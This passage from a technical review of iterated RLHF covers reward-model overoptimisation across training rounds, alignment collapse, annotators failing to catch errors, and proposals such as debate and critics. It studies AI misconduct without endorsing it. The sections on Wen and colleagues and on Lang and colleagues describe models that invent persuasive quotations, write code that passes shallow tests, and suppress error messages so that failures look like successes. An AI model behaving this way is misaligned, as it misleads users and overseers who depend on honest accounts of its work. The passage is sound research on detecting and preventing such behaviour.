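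Light-tailed errors don't guarantee improvement, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality, but they think real errors probably aren't independent of it. For instance, a reward model that overrates long answers makes its largest errors on answers that are too long to be good.

### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

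Gao and colleagues also worked out what their formula implies for repeated rounds. Suppose a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a newly trained proxy for each step that is as good as the first one was. Each step contributes the gold score for a distance of $d/k$, so the total is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \lambda \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \lambda \log d + \lambda \log k)$$

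The last term, $\lambda d \log k$, is the benefit of retraining. If each round stops at its peak, $k$ rounds gain $k$ times as much as one. Gao and colleagues had not tested this and did not expect it to hold for very many rounds.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. In each round, this model compared the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model on those comparisons, then trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty (a coefficient of 0.0001). The policy had 410 million parameters and the proxies had 70 or 160 million. The researchers repeated most settings with eight random seeds and one with four.

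After a single round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats (units based on natural logarithms). This is the total over an answer, so for answers near the limit of 256 tokens, or pieces of text, it is less than 1 nat per token. After four rounds, with the policy reset to its initial state each round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, consistent with the optimistic argument. But the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every setting.

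Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of running the rounds.

Training each new proxy on the labels from all rounds worked best, especially at divergences between 50 and 200 nats. Training on only the latest labels, or on a sample of the same size drawn from every round, worked less well but still clearly better than a single round.

When the proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, averaging the scores or parameters of successive proxies did about as well as using only the newest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores did nearly as well as pooling the labels, and so did rewarding each answer with the lowest score any proxy gave it.

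Restarting from the initial policy in every round was the most reliable choice. Policies carried forward from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

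Pooling also gave the proxy more data. By the fourth round, the pooled proxy had about 4,000 comparisons while the others had 1,000, and more data alone reduces overoptimisation in a single round. Wolf and colleagues did not train a proxy on 4,000 comparisons of the initial policy's answers, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from quantity. The better evidence for freshness is that proxies trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons beat the first-round proxy, which had the same number. Bai and colleagues' comparison at Anthropic, which used human annotators and also held the amount of data constant, likewise suggested that fresh data helps.

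The formula for repeated rounds assumes that each round builds on the last, so the failure of policies carried forward also casts doubt on the formula. Wolf and colleagues link the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become less varied. If a policy has almost stopped giving good answers, even a more accurate reward model has few of them to reward. Restarting restores the variety, but the policy then has to relearn the same things in every round, which may limit how far it can improve.

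In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues explain why the loop might never settle, even with endless rounds. They call a reward model performatively stable if retraining it on answers from the policy it produced would give the same reward model again. A known theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a point if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Training with a weak penalty generally violates this condition. With their penalty coefficient of 0.0001, a change of 0.001 in one answer's reward lead over another would change the optimal policy's odds between them by a factor of about 22,000. Real training stops well short of that optimum, so the calculation casts doubt on convergence but doesn't predict what the loop would do.

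### When the policy's answers retrain its reward model

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that the policy's answers determine the next reward model's training data. Ordinary training ignores this and treats the current reward model as fixed.

Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters, and $J(\theta,\phi)$ for the policy's average reward minus the KL charge. Retraining on the policy's answers gives the reward model new parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$, which minimise its training loss $L(\theta,\phi)$. A developer who looked one step ahead would maximise $J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, the score that the policy will get from the reward model its own answers produce. By the chain rule, the slope of this objective is

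$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

Ordinary training uses only $\partial J/\partial\theta$ and omits the parameter-steering term. This term is the effect of the reward model's parameters on the policy's score, multiplied by the effect of the policy on those parameters.

To find $d\phi^*/d\theta$, note that the loss has zero slope at its minimum, so $\partial L/\partial\phi = 0$ at $\phi^*(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating this condition with respect to $\theta$ gives

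$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi^2}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \phi^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}$$

Maximising the look-ahead objective amounts to ordinary training with an extra term added to each answer's reward. This term is the rate at which the policy's average reward would change if the reward model trained on slightly more of that answer.

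The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss function curves upward in every direction and so has a single minimum. Neural networks generally violate this assumption. Gauthier and colleagues checked it at 81 points along one of their training runs, and it failed at all of them.

They define alignment collapse as ordinary training failing to reach the policy that the look-ahead objective would select. In their account, the policy exploits answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers reinforces the errors. However, their appendix describes a milder process, in which the reward model corrects an overrated kind of answer only after the policy has moved on to another kind. Fresh labels then repair each error too late to help, but they don't entrench it.

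### Does looking ahead correct the reward model?

The look-ahead objective is sometimes exactly right. Suppose annotators score each answer numerically instead of comparing two answers, and the reward model learns to predict these scores by least squares. If the reward model can add a constant to all its predictions and has no penalty on its parameters, its average error on the policy's answers after retraining is zero. The policy's average reward then equals the average score that annotators would give, so maximising the look-ahead objective maximises the annotators' true average score minus the KL penalty, even if the reward model is too crude to score individual answers well.

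Comparisons don't determine the average reward in this way, because they show only differences in reward. Suppose a reward model's score depends only on whether an answer cites a government website, and answers that don't cite one score 0. The policy cites one in 90% of its answers, and all its answers are equally good. Annotators are indifferent to these citations, so the reward model learns to score answers that have them 0 as well, and the policy's average reward is 0.

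If the 10% of answers without a citation were replaced with terrible ones that lose to the others 90% of the time, every label would be accurate. But the reward model can only attribute the wins to the citations, so it would give answers with citations a lead of $\ln 9$, or 2.2. The policy's average reward would rise to about 2.0 even though its answers had become worse. Leaving aside the KL penalty, the look-ahead objective would favour this change. If one answer in each pair came from a fixed reference model that gives only good answers and cites websites half the time, the lead would be just 0.16, but it would still wrongly favour citations. A reward model that could recognise a terrible answer would have no reason to credit the citation.

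Gauthier and colleagues don't use the exact steering term in practice, because computing it for a large model is infeasible. Their method, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), considers only how training on an answer would change the reward for that same answer. With numerical scores, the correction is

$$-\,\bigl(r(x,y) - U(x,y)\bigr)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $U$ is the score the annotators would give. It penalises overrated answers and favors underrated ones, most strongly when the reward responds readily to retraining. They derive a similar correction for comparisons. In the citation example, it would give the terrible answers no bonus, because the weight on citations has no effect on their own scores. The approximation thus removes an incentive to corrupt the reward model that the exact term can contain.

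This correction requires knowing how annotators would judge every candidate answer. A second version, called lookahead FPO, estimates the reward model's error from that model's last two updates. If the latest update reduced an answer's lead over its rival, the method treats the earlier lead as too large and penalises the answer. In the language-model experiment described below, the estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time.

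Both versions push the policy toward annotators' judgements, so neither corrects annotator error.

### The experiment with Llama

Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open chat model. At each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight answers to a prompt, the method under test selected one, and the policy trained on it. A frozen copy of the starting model, serving as the annotator, compared the selected answer with one of its own, and the reward model trained on the result.

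Each trained policy then answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the answers with the policies' identities hidden. In the table, "full FPO" is the version that uses the simulated annotator while selecting answers.

| Comparison (A against B) | A wins | B wins | Ties | A's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
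| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Full FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Full FPO has a clear lead, but foresight may not be the whole reason. Full FPO used the simulated annotator's opinion of all eight candidates, while standard training used only its opinion of the selected answer. That extra information could improve results even if the theory of steering were wrong.

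Lookahead FPO didn't have this advantage, and its result is much weaker. It tied with standard training on 46% of the questions, and counting each tie as half a win lowers its win rate to 52.5%. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was also trained only once, so the test accounts for chance differences between questions but not between runs.

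The simulated annotator is a poor substitute for people. It scored an answer by the probability the frozen starting model assigned to its words, so it would score a common misconception above an unusual truth. The evaluation rewarded truthfulness instead, so it doesn't measure whether FPO kept the reward model close to the annotator's judgements. No comparison included the starting model, so the results can't show that standard training made its answers worse.

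The setup was also small in other ways, with training answers of at most 32 tokens and a reward model in which only the last layer was trained. Gauthier and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems right.

### Capacity, old labels and restarts

Better evidence of collapse comes from a toy problem in which Gauthier and colleagues knew the true quality of every output. The policy chose points in a ten-dimensional space, and quality peaked sharply around one target. The reward model, a small neural network with two layers of 32 units, retrained on the 50 most recent points. Under standard training, the policy moved toward the target and then drifted away. FPO reached the target with a correction that used the true quality.

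The researchers then varied the standard setup, running each variant with five random seeds. The table shows these results beside the relevant ones from Wolf and colleagues.

| Experiment | Data for the reward model | Policy in each round | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, 70M reward model | Labels from all rounds | Restarts | Best gold scores |
| Language model, 70M reward model | Sample from all rounds | Carried forward | Average gold score not above zero in rounds 3 and 4 |
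| Toy problem, 32 units per layer | Last 50 points | Carried forward | Stays far from the target |
| Toy problem, 32 units per layer | All points | Carried forward | Approaches the target |
| Toy problem, 256 units per layer | Last 50 points | Carried forward | Largely avoids collapse |

The two studies conflict much less than their conclusions suggest. In both, keeping all the old data made the loop work better. Collapse occurred when the reward model was small, had little access to old data and trained alongside a policy that never restarted. The Llama experiment had all of these features. Training adjusted only the last layer of its reward model and used each comparison once.

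Old labels help because they preserve earlier corrections. Suppose the first reward model overrates answers that name a government website, and the second round's labels remove the error. The policy stops naming websites and begins to write excessively long lists, which the new reward model overrates. If the third reward model trains only on the latest answers, its data contain no examples of how to score an answer that names a government website, and the original error can return. If the developer pools the labels from every round, they have to find each error only once. Keeping more of the recent data may not be enough, because in the toy problem, increasing the store from 1 point to 500 didn't consistently prevent collapse.

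A larger reward model helps for a related reason. A small one can't fit every kind of answer at once, so it becomes accurate on the answers that dominate its data and makes more errors on the rest. More labels of the same kind don't remove this limit. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that standard RLHF may miss the optimal policy even with unlimited labels if they all concern the initial policy's answers. They propose giving more weight to existing comparisons whose answers resemble the current policy's, which could reduce the need for new labels. But a small reward model fitted mainly to current answers may repeat errors that earlier labels had corrected.

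The evidence on restarts is more mixed. Wolf and colleagues found them valuable, yet the toy policy approached its target without any, as long as its reward model kept the full history. This may be because the toy policy is a point in space that can always move back the way it came, while a language model that has lost variety in its answers may almost never produce the better ones again. Nobody has run a language-model experiment that varies capacity, old labels and restarts together, so it isn't clear which matters most.

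Large developers' documented practices are closer to the settings that worked. Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all the preference data it had collected, and according to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic restarted its 2022 policies from the initial model in every round. These companies' reward models were also far larger than any proxy in the repeated-round experiments, although their policies were larger too. Fresh labels probably repair much of the reward-model error in such pipelines. But the four-round experiment still showed some overoptimisation at the end, so the repair seems to be partial even under good conditions.

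### Testing repair with real annotators

In all of these experiments, the simulated annotator is right by definition, so none of them can measure annotator error, the gap between $a$ and human intent, $h$. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and the two studies of repeated rounds share it. A gold model's standard also stays the same from the first answer to the last, whereas people may tire or change how they read the guidelines.

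An experiment with human annotators would need at least three groups of policies, with the same total number of labels for each group. The first group would get all its labels on the initial policy's answers. The second would get fresh labels in every round, pool them with the earlier ones and restart training from the initial policy. The third would also get fresh labels in every round, but would use only the latest ones and continue training the current policy. Keeping the totals equal would separate the benefit of fresh labels from the benefit of more labels, and several training runs per group would show how much the results vary by chance.

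After every round, new annotators who had labelled none of the training data would judge a sample of each policy's answers under ordinary working conditions, and experts with enough time and the right tools would judge the same answers. The questions should have agreed answers, so that the experts' verdicts are a reasonable measure of $h$. Disagreement between the reward model and the new annotators would measure reward-model error, and disagreement between the new annotators and the experts would measure annotator error. To detect a rise in the annotators' error rate from 50% to 55% with 80% power, the researchers would need about 1,600 independent judgements at each of the two points they compare.

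If fresh labels reduced both reward-model error and annotator error, the optimists' case would be much stronger. If they reduced reward-model error while annotator error grew, the reward model would be learning to reproduce annotators' mistakes more accurately. The result would then depend on how well annotators can judge the answers that training makes common.

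## Whether annotators can catch the errors that training produces

New labels can correct a mistake only if annotators prefer the answer without it, which usually requires noticing the mistake. Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree largely about what annotators can notice. Each round makes a model's mistakes rarer if annotators keep catching most of them, but if training produces mistakes that annotators miss, new labels can reward those mistakes.

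Suppose annotators notice the wrong number of electors in a fraction $q$ of comparisons, and then always choose the honest answer. When they don't notice, they choose the wrong answer with probability $s$ because it reads better. The wrong answer therefore wins a fraction $(1-q)s$ of the comparisons. If $s$ is 0.8, the honest answer wins most comparisons only when annotators notice the mistake more than 37.5% of the time. If they notice it half the time, the honest answer's reward is higher by 0.41. If they notice it 30% of the time, the wrong answer's reward is higher by 0.24, and training makes that answer more common.

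Annotators may also catch a smaller share of mistakes because the policy has improved. For example, a policy might make an obvious mistake in 20% of its answers and a subtle one in another 20%. If annotators catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 20% of the subtle ones, they catch 55% of all mistakes, and 18% of all answers are wrong but approved. If training eliminates the obvious mistakes, annotators catch only 20% of the remaining mistakes, but the share of answers that are wrong but approved falls to 16%. If training instead turns the obvious mistakes into subtle ones, annotators still catch 20% of mistakes, but that share rises to 32%. Researchers have to measure the policy's true accuracy as well as its approval rate to tell these cases apart.

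### People judging answers before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both on two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve coding problems from the APPS dataset, which have an average of 34 tests each.

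For the reading task, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against each of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgements, made without a time limit, of similar answers and arguments. The general one was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the coding task, there were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model. People in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly as two people's verdicts did with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

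Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated answers to questions about a passage. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience evaluated programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Each task used 250 questions.

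| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed in any of the three settings, which doesn't fit the benign explanation that training removes the obvious mistakes. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Part of the error rate may reflect doubt, because Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection even when the answer was right. That scoring can't explain the last row, which covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

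The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes on the reading task, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original one (558 seconds against 540). Yet 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading settings, and 90% in programming, made more errors when judging the trained model's output.

Their comments help explain why. On the reading task, both models invented evidence, but the original model's was sometimes irrelevant, and it sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model argued consistently for its choice and invented more convincing quotations and statistics. In programming, the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on the three to five tests they wrote themselves. Some of its wrong programs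 passed all of these. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with the correct reward, given only for right answers or for programs that passed every test. Accuracy rose, and people's approval of wrong answers increased much less than under the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, these models had no incentive to argue well, and evaluators often found their explanations unconvincing and chose "not sure". On programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the misleading behavior.

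An obvious objection is that the evaluators had too little time. Reading one of these passages at 250 words per minute takes about 15 minutes, five times as long as they had. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already established the right answers, so annotators with more time could have caught many of these mistakes. But developers may not pay for that much time. Wen and colleagues note that many of the people whose votes developers use spend about a minute on each comparison.

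The experiment also covers only one round of training. Still, a second round under the same conditions would probably collect labels similar to the evaluators' judgments of the trained models, and the evaluators approved most of those models' wrong answers on the reading task.

### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to extend this work and found serious problems in its code. The reading model received only about the first 482 tokens of each story. GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of these shortened stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward answers and arguments only for sounding right.

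A policy in that position can't learn to be correct. When they reran the original code, the policy learned to choose the same option about 98% of the time and defend it.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the general reward, this time giving both the policy and the reward model the full stories. They also switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the stories for the policy and withheld them from the reward model, accuracy barely exceeded chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the full stories therefore explains most of the gain.

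The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate annotators who don't have time to check a long text. The second point is somewhat persuasive, since annotators often judge answers without reading the sources. However, it doesn't justify withholding the story from the policy, and the original paper mentions neither choice.

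The reading experiments support a narrower claim than the original one. The human evaluators had the whole story and were still misled, so their error rates are accurate for the models tested. But the policy couldn't find the right answer and its reward model couldn't recognise it, so the experiments are poor evidence about what happens when a developer gives both models the relevant text.

The programming result is more credible. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a 384-token limit on each program may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. They did not rerun the programming experiment, the reading task with the task-specific reward, or any of the human evaluations, so nobody has yet shown how well people judge the corrected model's answers.

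*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides more evidence for the general pattern. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top satisfaction rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, an increase of 48% over the original model. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. But these ratings don't measure whether evaluators would have found the misleading statements if they had been looking for them.

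### When annotators see only part of what the model did

In the experiments above, a careful annotator with enough time had all the information needed to find the mistake. Annotators lack that information when an assistant runs commands or searches the web in the background and they see only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses annotators who honestly report which outcome they believe is better but must guess at what they can't see.

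Suppose an assistant is asked to install software, and the installation works half the time. The assistant can run the installation normally, run it with a command that suppresses error messages, or skip it. Lang and colleagues use this scenario, but the numbers here are simpler than theirs. A successful installation is worth 4, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and skipping is worth 0. A hidden failure is worth −3, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing.

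Annotators see only the log. A successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. An empty log could mean a hidden failure, worth −3, or a skipped installation, worth 0. Annotators put the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, so they value an empty log at 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.6.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as annotators see it |
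|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and suppresses errors | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.6 |

Suppressing errors looks best to annotators, even though installing normally is the best behavior. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, they prefer an empty log to a visible error 80% of the time, without being careless, biased or dishonest. A reward model that fits their choices perfectly will still score hiding failures higher, and more labels of the same kind won't correct this.

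The result depends on how suspicious annotators are. If they believed that more than two thirds of empty logs hid a failure, installing normally would look best. After training, every empty log hides a failure, because the policy always suppresses errors. An annotator who knew this would value an empty log at −3, and the incentive to suppress errors would disappear. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly which policy had produced the logs would make no systematic error. Repeated rounds could therefore fix the problem if annotators learned what the current policy does. They wouldn't learn this by reading more logs, but they could learn it in other ways, such as auditing some full sessions.

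Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Let $V(\pi)$ be a policy's true average value and $V_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$ its average value as annotators see it. Let $E^+(\pi)$ be the average amount by which annotators overestimate outcomes, counting zero when they don't, and $E^-(\pi)$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. A policy shows deceptive inflation if both $E^+$ and $V_{\mathrm{obs}}$ are higher than they are for a reference policy. In the example, $E^+$ is 1.2 for suppressing errors and 0 for installing normally. The definition applies whether or not the policy intends to deceive anyone.

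A policy can also waste effort on looking good. If annotators suspect that a short log means skipped work, the policy may print pages of detail that the user doesn't want, to show that it did the job. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where both $E^-$ and the true value $V$ are lower than under the reference.

They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever RLHF on partial observations leads to the wrong policy, assuming that what annotators see depends only on what happened, without chance. The proof is short. By definition,

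$$V_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) - V(\pi) = E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that maximizes the true value $V$ but not the apparent value $V_{\mathrm{obs}}$, and let $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ be one that maximizes $V_{\mathrm{obs}}$ but not $V$. Then $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ has a higher $V_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and a lower $V$ than $\pi^*$, so $V_{\mathrm{obs}} - V$ is larger for $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$. Since this difference equals $E^+ - E^-$, $\pi_{\mathrm{obs}}$ must have a higher $E^+$ (deceptive inflation), a lower $E^-$ (overjustification), or both. The theorem also covers DPO, because the problem is in the labels.

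A developer who knew what annotators believe when they see each log could correct for those beliefs. In four small simulations, standard training never found the best policy, while training that used the annotators' true beliefs found it three times, once apparently by luck. Training with true beliefs failed in a version of the installation task because two kinds of success look identical in the log, so labels can't distinguish them. Nobody has written down what real annotators believe, so showing them more of what happened looks more practical.

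### Help for human judges

Optimists can reply that annotators can get help. Developers can hire experts or give annotators more time. They can also split an answer into claims that are easy to check separately, have a second model write a critique, or stage a debate in which two models defend opposing answers.

Suppose an answer makes 20 factual claims, one of them false, and an annotator has time to check three. Checking three at random catches the false claim 15% of the time. If a critic lists four suspicious claims and includes the false one 80% of the time, checking three from the list at random catches it 60% of the time. By the earlier calculation, that increase could be enough for training on the labels to correct the mistake instead of reinforcing it.

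Model-written critiques help somewhat. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which they helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critiques also reported flaws that did not exist. In the paper's own tests, which used AI models as judges, adding a critic reduced approval of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the first critique. If people behave similarly, a developer would do better to spend money on checking one critique than on a long debate.

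The best recent experiment with human judges is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). It involved 507 people and 10 unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft ever had a working market. People first chose which of two statements they believed, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the topic.

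Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single model argued for one of the statements, which was right half the time, and accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Consultancy is closer to ordinary annotation, where a policy defends its own answer and nobody argues against it. The best protocol for combining several people's votes, which weighted them, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

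The improvement from debate is encouraging, but 57.6% is not high when guessing gives 50%. The reported percentages match 38 and 53 correct choices out of 92, and with a sample that size the final accuracy wouldn't be clearly better than chance. The increase on related questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant, although Carro and colleagues say the benefit carries over to them. Consultancy may also look unfairly bad when half the consultants have to defend a false statement, as Elasky and colleagues note, because a policy in training usually defends an answer it produced itself.

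A one-sided argument can mislead a judge by obscuring relevant evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that this caused many of the judges' errors in earlier experiments with human consultants. Judges may also do worse when they know that an AI system is usually right. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which presents two studies of human judges, concludes that it is hard to help people who can see the output of such a system.

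Experts miss many errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct assessments. Ignoring false alarms, a 44% catch rate would be just enough for the correct answer to win most comparisons in the calculation with $s = 0.8$. A more convincing wrong answer, with $s = 0.95$, would still win 53% of its comparisons.

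### When the policy trains against the help

All of these tests with people used models that had not trained against the judges they faced. In RLHF, a policy that trains on assisted labels can learn to make whatever mistakes the assistance misses. Suppose that after this training, the critic in the example above lists the false claim only 10% of the time. An annotator who checks only the listed claims catches it 7.5% of the time, half as often as one who ignores the critic and checks at random. The developer can retrain the critic, but this requires labels from someone who can find the new mistakes.

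Training experiments so far have mostly used AI judges, with mixed results. Carro and colleagues describe two from 2026. In the first, Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train debaters, with a weaker language model as judge. This improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In the second, Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking under debate training than under standard training on AI feedback.

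These results suggest that an opponent can make exploitation harder without ruling it out. They don't show whether an opponent would protect human annotators, whose weaknesses differ from those of AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate helped people but gave no consistent benefit to weaker models. Apparently no one has published an experiment that trained a policy for several rounds on labels from people with this kind of help, then measured how many of the policy's mistakes those people still caught.

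### What persuasion research implies for annotation

A policy might also win approval by persuading annotators, and current models are very good at persuading people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a political position before and after a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader. AI systems shifted opinions 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In the fourth, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, an AI system increased donations by more than three times as much as canvassers did.

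The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems averaged 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited an AI system to human message length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That is a correlation between group averages, so it doesn't prove that each extra claim persuades.

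People seemed largely unable to tell when the claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. If annotators read the same way, a long answer full of confident claims could win comparisons whether or not the claims are true, and a reward model would learn to favor such answers.

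But annotators have a different job from Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, who were discussing political opinions or a donation and had not been asked to find errors or paid for accurate verdicts. The participants also spent a median of 14 minutes talking with a system instructed to persuade them, while an annotator often reads two answers from the same policy. If both answers are equally persuasive, persuasion gives neither an advantage. It could still do harm by making true and false answers equally convincing, because the label would then depend on something else, such as length. Training would favor falsehood specifically only if wrong answers were more persuasive than right ones, which these experiments don't show.

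Five to ten months later, the AI systems' average effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Annotators judge an answer immediately after reading it, when persuasion is likely to be strongest, so a label can record a reaction that later fades. Shorter answers might reduce this risk, but they would also leave out information that some users need.

### Counting the wrong answers that people approve

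The multi-round experiment with human annotators, outlined earlier, could settle much of this if researchers also recorded how often an answer is both wrong and approved. This rate is the product

$$m_t = e_t f_t$$

where $e_t$ is the share of the policy's answers in round $t$ that are wrong, and $f_t$ is the share of those wrong answers that annotators approve. In Wen and colleagues' reading task with the general reward, $e$ was about half throughout, so $m$ rose from roughly 22% to 35%. If a better pipeline cut $e$ from 40% to 20% while $f$ rose from 30% to 50%, $m$ would fall from 12% to 10%, even though the remaining mistakes had become harder to catch.

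One group of policies would train on labels from unaided annotators, and another on labels from annotators with a critic and more time. As in the earlier design, new annotators and experts would judge the answers after each round. The annotators would judge them both with and without the help, and the experts would check the original sources and the full record of any actions before reading the policy's arguments. Each batch should also include some answers from the first round. If annotators approve more of the mistakes in those answers than before, the annotators have changed. If they catch those mistakes as often as before but miss the new ones, training has made the mistakes harder to see.

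Detecting a rise in $f$ from 40% to 50% with 80% power would take independent judgements of about 385 wrong answers in each of the two rounds compared, or about 1,900 answers per round if a fifth are wrong. A steady fall in $m$ with unaided labels would support the optimists, while a rise in both $m$ and annotators' approval would support the pessimists. If $m$ fell and then rose in the group with help, the policy would probably have learned to make mistakes that the critic doesn't flag.

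## What happens when users supply the feedback

Annotators miss errors partly because they judge answers to questions that other people asked. The person who asked knows what they wanted, and may later find out whether the program ran or the advice worked. Developers of popular chatbots can collect these users' reactions for free, through thumbs-up buttons, heart emojis and records of who keeps chatting. Such feedback might bring annotators' judgements, $a$, closer to human intent, $h$, but it could also reward flattery, since the users giving it are the people being flattered.

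### How a reaction differs from a paid comparison

Unlike paid annotators, users react only when they feel like it, and they judge a single answer by their own standards. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that users of the company's chatbot gave a "Love" reaction (a heart) to about 0.1% of its messages.

If only people who liked an answer give it a heart, the chance of a heart is a product:

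$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{liked}) \times P(\text{pressed} \mid \text{liked})$$

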